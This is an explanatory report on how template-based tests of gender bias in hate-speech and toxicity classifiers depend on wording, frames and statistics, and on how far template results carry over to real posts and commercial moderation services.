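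*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) measures fairness by balanced accuracy for each group, which improves when a model makes fewer errors, not when its errors are more equal. With an ordinary prompt, a language model scored 72.5% for women. It flagged no harmless statements but caught only 45% of the hateful ones. A model that classified 72.5% of each kind correctly would get the same score, but it would miss half as many hateful statements about women and flag more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

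## Do the results depend on the choice of templates and words?

The results depend on the choice of templates and words, often so much that two researchers testing the same classifier could publish quite different figures. The direction of a gap is usually more stable than its size, but rewording sometimes reverses the direction.

### Same meaning, different score

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of earlier bias tests while trying to keep their meaning. They changed the tense, swapped in synonyms or just added an exclamation mark, and a small group of experts voted on which rewordings to keep. They covered four tasks: toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, filling in a missing word, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

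For toxicity detection, they took five frames from a newer version of the Dixon test set and wrote 43 rewordings of them. For example, "You are a [adjective] [identity term]" became "I think you are a [adjective] [identity term]". The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained on comments by Wikipedia editors. The table shows the equality differences for the original frames and the average for the rewordings of each.

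| Original frame | Sentences | FPED, original | FPED, reworded | FNED, original | FNED, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [name] is a [adjective] [identity term] | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
| You are a [adjective] [identity term] | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Being [identity term] is [adjective] | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| [verb] [identity term] | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
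| I am/hate [identity term] | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
| All | 75,700 | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

Overall, the FPED fell by a quarter and the FNED more than doubled. A developer who rejected any classifier with an FNED above 2 would have accepted this one on the original frames and rejected it on the reworded ones. (The overall FPED of 7.69 supports the earlier estimate of 7.41 per run for Dixon's own model.)

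The original frames differ even more. The FPED for "You are a..." is five times the FPED for "Being...". This difference doesn't show in the overall figure because 95% of the sentences come from a single frame. The figures for "I am/hate" are sensitive to single errors, because that frame has only one harmless and one abusive sentence for each of about 50 terms. One false positive is enough to produce an FPED of 1.96.

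These totals cover all identity terms, so they don't show whether the result for "female" changed. The closest evidence for gender comes from sentiment analysis. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether sentences about men or women received significantly more positive scores in each frame, and the result changed in 13 of the 40 rewordings. In nine of those 13, a significant difference became insignificant, which can happen even when the gap hardly changes. Overall, scores favoured men in 28 of the 40 rewordings and women in only one.

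The missing-word task was much less stable. With the frame "[person] is [trait]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) studied two tasks other than abuse detection. One was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They counted how often a model changed its answer when "he" became "she", then added irrelevant details such as "who just returned from the beach". On the original sentences, the large version of a question-answering model changed its answer slightly less often than the medium one (15.4% against 16.7%). With a detail added after the occupation named in the sentence, the large version changed its answer much more often than the medium one (23.5% against 14.8%). Which version appeared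 less biased therefore depended on whether the sentences included an irrelevant detail.

Adding one word to a template can also change whether a test finds bias. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, measured whether the language model BERT-large associated good traits more with men or with women. They found that it favoured men with templates such as "my mother is cautious", but found no bias when the templates included the word "personality".

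### A thousand sentences from twenty frames

A classifier tends to succeed or fail on sentences from the same template together, so they are not independent observations. The results of most template studies are therefore less precise than their thousands of sentences suggest.

A test with 20 frames and 50 harmless adjectives gives 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 matching sentences about men. If a classifier treats the genders alike in 18 of the frames, but flags every sentence about women and none about men in the other two, the gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points.

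To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher can draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. Its width depends on the unit drawn, such as individual sentences or whole templates.

| What the researcher draws | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs of sentences | 8 to 12 points |
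| 20 frames, each with all its sentences | 0 to 25 points |

The 100 extra false positives are only two separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from two frames that the researcher happened to write and that the classifier handles badly. Drawing pairs of sentences wrongly counts them as 100. When the researcher draws frames instead, about 12% of the draws include neither of the two and show no gap. Another researcher who wrote 20 different frames could easily find no gap either.

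Real classifiers are rarely this consistent within a frame. A standard formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

effective number of sentences = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sentences, m is the number per frame, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same frame. Even when ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 pairs in the example give about as much information as 170 independent pairs.

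In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends a similar correction for any test with groups of related questions. One maths test repeats each question in several languages, much as a template repeats a sentence with several terms. The correction raised that test's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Even intervals from resampled frames are probably too narrow when there are only 20 frames. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated data that common methods, including resampling, understate uncertainty in small tests. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 20 frames, every resample has an error rate of zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would run from 0 to 16%. No formula can correct for a fault that all the frames share, such as all being compliments.

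It therefore helps more to add frames than to add words. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight large language models about 200 stereotypes using hundreds of templates, then checked how well a sample of 200 answers could reproduce each model's overall score. The average error was 10.6 points when all 200 answers came from one template, but 1.9 points when the researchers drew them at random from the whole collection. (The templates also differed in task and tone, so rewording alone would probably make less difference.)

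A large test set can still be built from few templates. *HolisticBias*, the dataset introduced in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), has 460,000 prompts made from 26 templates.

### Words that can swing a result

A single filler word can create a noticeable gap between the genders. In the test set that Sobhani and colleagues published, each harmless adjective appears in 27 of the 501 harmless sentences for each gender. If a classifier flagged "lovely" only when it described a woman, that would add more than five percentage points to the gap. Recalculating the gap with each filler word left out in turn would show whether it depends on one word.

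Very strong filler words can also hide a gap. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial people. The name tended to affect a toxicity model's score less when the comment already scored high. If identity terms work the same way, a test that uses only extreme insults will miss differences that appear with milder ones.

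Some frames are ungrammatical with certain terms. Seshadri's most common frame produces "Alex is a kind gay". A rewording that adds "person" fixes this sentence but turns "Alex is a kind woman" into "Alex is a kind woman person". Part of the change in Seshadri's results may therefore come from repairing or breaking the grammar. Strange sentences can also hide bias. When Shrestha and colleagues examined the most biased of their seven models on one trait, they rarely found significant bias in sentences to which the model assigned a low probability.

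Singular and plural terms often need different frames, since "You are a..." takes "woman" and "I hate..." takes "women". If a researcher compares the average results for the two words, any difference may come from the frames. HolisticBias avoids ungrammatical sentences by specifying which form fits each slot, but the researcher still has to compare singular terms with other singular terms in the same frames.

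Rare terms are a problem because a classifier may not recognize them, as probably happened with the rare verbs and perhaps "nonna" in the Italian competition. The length of the word list also matters. Shrestha and colleagues first used 94 pairs of gendered words, then only seven common pairs. With the shorter list, BERT-large's bias score fell for all nine traits, and by more than half for six. But the share of the variation explained by gender changed little, so the results from the two lists differed less than the drop in scores suggests.

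Selvam and colleagues found a similar problem with occupations. They repeatedly drew a random tenth of a list of 164 occupations and recalculated each model's score. The results for three of the models overlapped so much that their ranking could depend on which occupations were drawn. Scores varied less with larger samples.

Paired words can also differ in more than gender. People often call adult women "girls" but less often call adult men "boys", and "female" as a noun can sound contemptuous in a way that "male" usually doesn't. A classifier that gives "females" a higher score than "males" may have learned a real difference in how people use the two words. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with names, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score. If a gap appears with "female" and "male" but not with "daughter" and "son", the classifier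 is probably not reacting to gender alone.

### Why use fixed frames at all?

Despite these problems, templates avoid a weakness of ordinary posts, which differ in topic, tone and length as well as in whom they mention. The false-positive gap shrank when Wang and Song compared groups on matched sentences, which shows that unmatched sentences can exaggerate the gap.

Rewording studies can also exaggerate how much wording matters. Some of Seshadri's rewordings change the meaning, for example by replacing a command to do something to a group with the claim that people in that group "should be" treated that way. And language models sometimes answer the same question differently. Gan and colleagues found that answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings of a question and in 6.3% across three identical repeats, so only the difference between these figures is evidence that wording matters.

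Results depend less on any one frame in larger test suites with checked labels, such as HateCheck, which Seshadri and colleagues recommend. Resampling by template also works much better with HateCheck's 421 shared templates than with 20. Real comments can also serve as frames. Prabhakaran and colleagues used 1,000 comments from each of four sources and estimate that changing the name could reverse the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments classified as toxic, depending on the threshold. Swapping "she" and "he" would probably have a smaller effect than swapping the names of controversial people.

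### What a template study should report

Recent work on language models shows that the prompt can also change the result. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested which pronouns six models chose for people with particular physical features. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models used "he" less and "they" more. Changing the prompts of two published gender bias tests also reversed the direction of the bias in some cases. Gao and Kreiss recommend using varied prompts and reporting the range of results.

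Rewording a prompt can also change how often a model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate the intelligence of people at given coordinates. The model refused 10% of the time with the original prompt and 61% of the time when the rating scale was reversed. If an abuse test ignored refusals, it could compare women and men on different sets of sentences.

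In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on questions that either ask about each group separately or make the model choose between them. An isolated question might be "Should the school hire Mary?", and a comparative one "Should the school hire Mary or James?" Comparative questions usually produced much larger gender gaps when the question lacked the information needed to answer it. When asked who was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, Llama 3.1 70B had a preference gap of 0.95 in the comparative version and 0.22 in the isolated one, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the same gender.

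These results came from prompts that told the models to reason step by step. Without that instruction, six of the ten main models had a smaller gap in the comparative version of the toxic-sentence test. The advantage of comparison in exposing bias therefore depends on the prompt.

Marcuzzi and colleagues advise researchers to use comparative questions as a stress test and developers to prefer isolated ones in practice. For abuse classifiers, the isolated design is the natural choice for the main result, because a website usually has to judge each post separately. A comparative test could reveal a slight tendency to rate insults to women as less hateful. But a forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a consistent one, and its result is not an error rate.

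Gan and colleagues want bias reports to document the task and wording as well as the score. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a template study should report:

- all the frames, identity terms and filler words, and the number of frames as well as the number of sentences
- the false positive and false negative rates for each term and each frame, so that readers can see the direction of any gap and which sentences cause it
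- the threshold or the full prompt, whether the model judged sentences separately or compared them, and how often it refused
- the range of results across several wordings, and the result after leaving out each filler word and each pair of terms in turn
- an interval calculated by resampling frames, with the female and male versions of each sentence kept together

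## Does an equal score on templates mean fair treatment of real posts?

A classifier with an equal score on templates can still treat real posts unfairly. An equal score means the classifier treats words such as "woman" and "man" alike in sentences researchers wrote. Real posts about women also differ from posts about men in topic and tone, and a classifier can respond to those differences.

### What templates leave out

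HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, while comments about women average 72 in one collection of online comments that Hartmann and colleagues used to audit commercial moderation services.

Röttger and colleagues kept HateCheck simple on purpose. Each sentence appears without earlier messages or information about the speaker. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. This simplicity makes a classifier's mistakes easy to interpret, but the test can't reveal some common ones.

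A classifier that scores equally on templates can still miss harassment that contains no identity term, such as "Shouldn't you be at home with your children?", sent to a female politician. Perspective caught more than 95% of HateCheck's explicit insults and threats. When Hartmann and colleagues ran it on real posts from a collection that focuses on implied hostility and stereotypes, it missed 55% of the hateful ones, and OpenAI's service missed 53%. These figures cover all groups, and some of the difference may come from how the two collections define hate.

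A classifier can also wrongly flag a long post because it quotes abuse. HateCheck includes one-line quotations, but no 200-word posts in which a woman repeats the messages she has received and describes their effect on her. Most of the hateful words in such a post are someone else's. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of each service's false positives and found that 6% to 9% were posts criticising other people's hate speech.

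They also estimated how much each word contributed to the false positives. "Breast" was among the top five for Microsoft's service on one collection, and "raped" was among the top five for Google's on another. Women who write about breast cancer or being raped need these words. A test that swaps "women" and "men" cannot detect this problem, because "breast" and "raped" are not identity terms.

Reclaimed insults are hard to classify because their meaning depends on the speaker. A woman may call her friends "bitches" affectionately, while a stranger who calls them that probably means it as an insult. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs, including 100 with "bitch". Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming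 that the author belonged to the group.

The systems did better on "bitch" than on the other two slurs, but across all three slurs, no system's agreement with the annotators exceeded 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers built it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so posts are an unusual input for it. OpenAI's newer moderation model gave many derogatory uses of "bitch" hate scores near zero.

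### Measuring the gap on real text

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's results on templates with its results on real comments. Crowdworkers read 450,000 comments and recorded which genders, religions and other identities each one referred to. A comment could therefore count as about women without containing any word from a fixed list, and could count as about both women and men.

| | Comments | Share toxic |
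|---|---|---|
| About women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| About men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| All comments, including those not checked for identity | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |

On the templates, the newer of two versions of Perspective scored 0.99 or higher on all three AUCs for both "female" and "male". On the real comments, the AUCs were lower and varied more between groups. Borkan and colleagues list men among the groups with the least bias towards toxicity, and Black, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people among those with the most. Women are on neither list. This suggests that Perspective treated comments about women somewhat worse than comments about men, though the templates showed almost no difference.

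The templates' short length is probably not the reason, because the older version was more biased on short real comments than on long ones. A likelier reason is that the templates are so obviously rude or harmless that a small shift in score rarely matters. The identity terms with the worst template results did match the groups with the worst results on real comments. A bad template result is therefore a useful warning, but a good one is only weak evidence that the classifier treats real comments fairly.

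Sobhani and Delany looked for a cheaper way to find test posts, without paying people to label them. They developed two techniques for picking out posts about women or men from an existing data set:

- **Identity term sampling** counts the male and female words in a post, using a fixed list, and assigns the post to the gender with more. It leaves out ties.
- **Identity term pattern extraction** looks for nine grammatical patterns in a fixed order, starting with the subject of the sentence, and uses the first one that contains a gendered word.

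The two techniques can disagree. "She blocked two men and reported another man" has more male words than female ones, so the first technique would assign it to men. The second would assign it to women, because the subject is "she".

Sobhani and Delany used the second technique to measure bias because it usually finds more posts. They trained BERT classifiers on three data sets and tested them on held-out posts from the same sources.

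| Data | Extra false positives for women, in points | Extra false negatives for men, in points | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist and racist tweets | 8.6 | 9.3 | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 8.3 | 2.0 | 93.0% | 73.0% |
| Posts with stereotypes and implied hostility | 10.9 | 3.3 | 80.8% | 78.5% |

All three classifiers flagged harmless posts about women more often than harmless posts about men, and missed less abuse in posts about women. For the first two data sets, Sobhani's earlier template tests found differences in the same direction with a different network.

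Sobhani and Delany report only accuracy for the templates, so we cannot tell whether the two methods agree on the size of the gap. They conclude from the low accuracy that templates do not reflect the content of the data. That seems right, but unrepresentative sentences could still give a reasonable estimate of the gap.

Unlike templates, real posts about women and men can differ in more than their gendered words. Harmless posts about women may be harder to classify, for example because more of them discuss sexism. But when Sobhani and Delany added gender-swapped copies of the gendered training posts, the false positive gaps fell to 6.0, 5.3 and 3.2 points, with almost no change in accuracy. Swapping words in the training data does not make the test posts easier, so at least part of the original gap probably came from what the classifiers had learned about gendered words.

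Errors in assigning gender could also hide some of the gap. On online comments whose gender was known, the pattern technique was correct for 94% of the comments it assigned to women but only 72% of those it assigned to men. If more than a quarter of the "male" posts are really about women, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Neither technique recognises names, and both leave out posts without gendered words, so these tests also miss harassment that contains no such words.

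### Commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues write that women "consistently received the most accurate moderation" from the five services they audited in 2024. Their own figures are more mixed. The table gives the pinned AUC for women, and where women ranked among the groups in each collection. (The researchers balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group, which avoids the measure's best-known fault.)

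| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.95 (2nd of 8) | 0.86 (3rd of 6) | 0.86 (1st of 8) |
| Google | 0.61 (4th) | 0.68 (3rd) | 0.76 (1st) |
| Microsoft | 0.73 (1st) | 0.76 (4th) | 0.71 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 0.79 (4th) | 0.86 (5th) | 0.82 (8th) |
| Perspective | 0.94 (3rd) | 0.89 (3rd) | 0.90 (1st) |

Women came first in 5 of the 15 comparisons and last in one. A group can rank high and still be moderated poorly. For Google's service on Civil Comments, women ranked above half of the groups with a score of 0.61, which is not far above guessing.

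OpenAI's service seemed the least biased when Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms, but on ToxiGen it was worse at telling hateful statements from harmless ones when they were about women than when they were about any other group. ToxiGen's statements are machine-written, and only 202 of them are about women, so the low rank could be due to chance.

The researchers also swapped identity terms in real posts from HateXplain, including 2,294 with female terms. The average effect of female terms was again fairly small. Across groups, however, the effect of a swap varied more between posts than between templates, because it depended on the rest of the post. The average can therefore be small even if the identity term makes a big difference in some posts.

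At least two of the five services are closing. Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, just before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. OpenAI still offers a moderation service, but Chance and Chang tested a newer model than the one in the audit.

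Perspective's closure also matters because many researchers used its scores to measure toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues draw lessons from the closure for the tools such research depends on. Once the service is gone, outside researchers won't be able to rerun the same tests to check the published results for women.

### When the writer is a woman

Most template tests vary who a sentence is about. Marcé and Poliak (2022), in *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*, varied who appeared to have written it. They put a phrase such as "Vanessa tweeted" or "Matthew tweeted" before each of 860 tweets, using 212 names and pronouns to make 182,320 texts. They ran three classifiers on these texts: a simple network that averages word vectors, a network that reads the words in both directions, and BERT.

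All three classifiers flagged slightly more tweets with male names, by 0.35 to 0.49 percentage points. BERT, for example, flagged 26.6% of the tweets with male names and 26.1% of those with female names. Marcé and Poliak suggest that the classifiers may reflect a stereotype that men use more offensive language, but they consider the effect too small to be convincing. With so many texts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

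This is good evidence that an author's name had little effect on these classifiers, but much weaker evidence that they treat women's posts fairly, because only the supposed author changed and the tweets stayed the same. When Huang and colleagues compared tweets by real women and men, the false positive rates differed by about 5.5 points for three of four classifiers. Their classifiers and tweets were different from these, and the direction of the gap is unknown, but the contrast suggests that what people write about and how they write it matter more than the name attached to it.

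A classifier can pass a template test and still treat women's real posts unfairly. For example, a hypothetical classifier that ignores gendered words would pass any template test that swaps them. It might still wrongly flag half of all harmless posts that quote or describe abuse, but only 1% of other harmless posts. If women write about abuse more often than men do, it would wrongly flag a larger share of women's harmless posts.

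| Author | Harmless posts that quote or describe abuse | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6% | 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 1% = 3.9% |
| Men | 2% | 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.0% |

The classifier flags women's harmless posts twice as often as men's, although it would treat a man's account of abuse the same way. Swapping more names or pronouns would not reveal this difference. A researcher would need real posts by women and men, labelled by people who had read them in context.

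### Should swapping "women" for "men" ever change the verdict?

Many of these tests assume that a classifier should give the same verdict when a sentence about women is changed to be about men. There is a good case for this. If a site deletes "I hate women" but leaves "I hate men" online, the only reason for the difference is the sex of the people attacked. HateCheck's definition of hate speech protects men as well as women on the basis of sex, and its list of protected characteristics draws on laws such as Britain's Equality Act and the US Civil Rights Act. An equal rule also spares a site from deciding which groups deserve more protection, which would be controversial and might need to differ between countries.

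The main objection is that swapping a word can change what a sentence means. "She only got the job because she's a woman" belittles a woman, while "He only got the job because he's a man" is more likely to be a complaint about discrimination against women. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. They warn that requiring equal scores for these pairs can harm the more vulnerable group.

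They also trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty for giving a comment different scores when one identity term replaced another. With a strong penalty, the average score difference on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.14, while the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.14.

The classifier's overall AUC hardly changed, but it caught fewer toxic comments containing identity terms. It missed 83 that the original classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20. This gives the objection some support, but the other 56 errors need a different explanation. Perhaps the classifier now treated identity terms in general as weaker evidence of toxicity.

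Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. This didn't work because the classifier learned nearly identical representations of the identity terms, so it also gave similar scores to toxic comments that differed only in those terms.

Someone who favours equal verdicts can accept this and exclude pairs whose meaning changes when the gender is swapped. That leaves pairs such as "I hate women" and "I hate men", which express the same attitude towards different people. Anyone who favours different verdicts for these has to appeal to history or to the effects of hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, define hate speech as an act of discrimination that works to deny people equal opportunities and rights. "Women should not be allowed to vote" calls for something many governments once enforced. The same sentence about men is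 also hostile, but hardly anyone would see it as a realistic threat to men's rights.

The best objection to the historical view is that it makes the verdict depend on a judgement about society that a moderator can't make reliably for each post. It could also give less protection to a man attacked for being a man, whatever men's position in general. Supporters can answer that ordinary rules against threats and harassment still protect him. They can also argue for dealing with attacks on women first if these do more damage, without calling attacks on men harmless.

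Anyone who labels a test's abusive sentences has to take a position on this disagreement, and the test can't settle it. People disagree much less about harmless sentences. Hardly anyone thinks a site should flag "I am a woman" and pass "I am a man". Garg and colleagues focused on harmless comments for this reason, although they note exceptions such as "black power" and "white power". A gap in false positives is therefore usually easier to call unfair than a gap in detected abuse.

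### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

Whether a biased score harms anyone, and whom, depends on what the site does with it. Dixon and colleagues argued this with the word "gay", and it is also true of words for women. Suppose a classifier gives "My wife starts chemotherapy on Monday" a score of 0.7, but would give it 0.4 with "husband". It also gives a hateful post about women 0.4, but would give the same post 0.7 if it were about another group. The first two uses of the score in the table come from Dixon's example, and the others extend it.

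| What the site does | Harmless post about a wife scores too high | Hateful post about women scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes posts that score above 0.6 | The writer loses the post | The abuse stays online |
| Has moderators read every post before publication, highest scores first | The post appears sooner and other writers wait longer | A moderator can still reject it before anyone sees it |
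| Publishes everything, then has moderators read the highest-scoring posts | The post stays up unless a moderator wrongly removes it | The abuse stays online until a moderator reaches it, if one ever does |
| Shows the lowest-scoring posts first | Fewer people see the post | More people see the abuse |

Review before publication protects people only if the moderators use their own judgement. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. A moderator who does so may reject a harmless post because the classifier gave it a high score.

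When moderators can read only some posts, false positives can also cause them to miss abuse. Suppose they read the 100 highest-scoring posts each day, and the word "wife" or "woman" pushes 30 harmless posts into that group and 30 others out. If 20 of those 30 are abusive, they stay online, and some may be attacks on women.

Sorting by score does not necessarily put the worst abuse first, either. According to Perspective's documentation, the score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe it is, so a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.7. A mild insult that contains "bitch" could therefore rank above a carefully worded threat against a woman.
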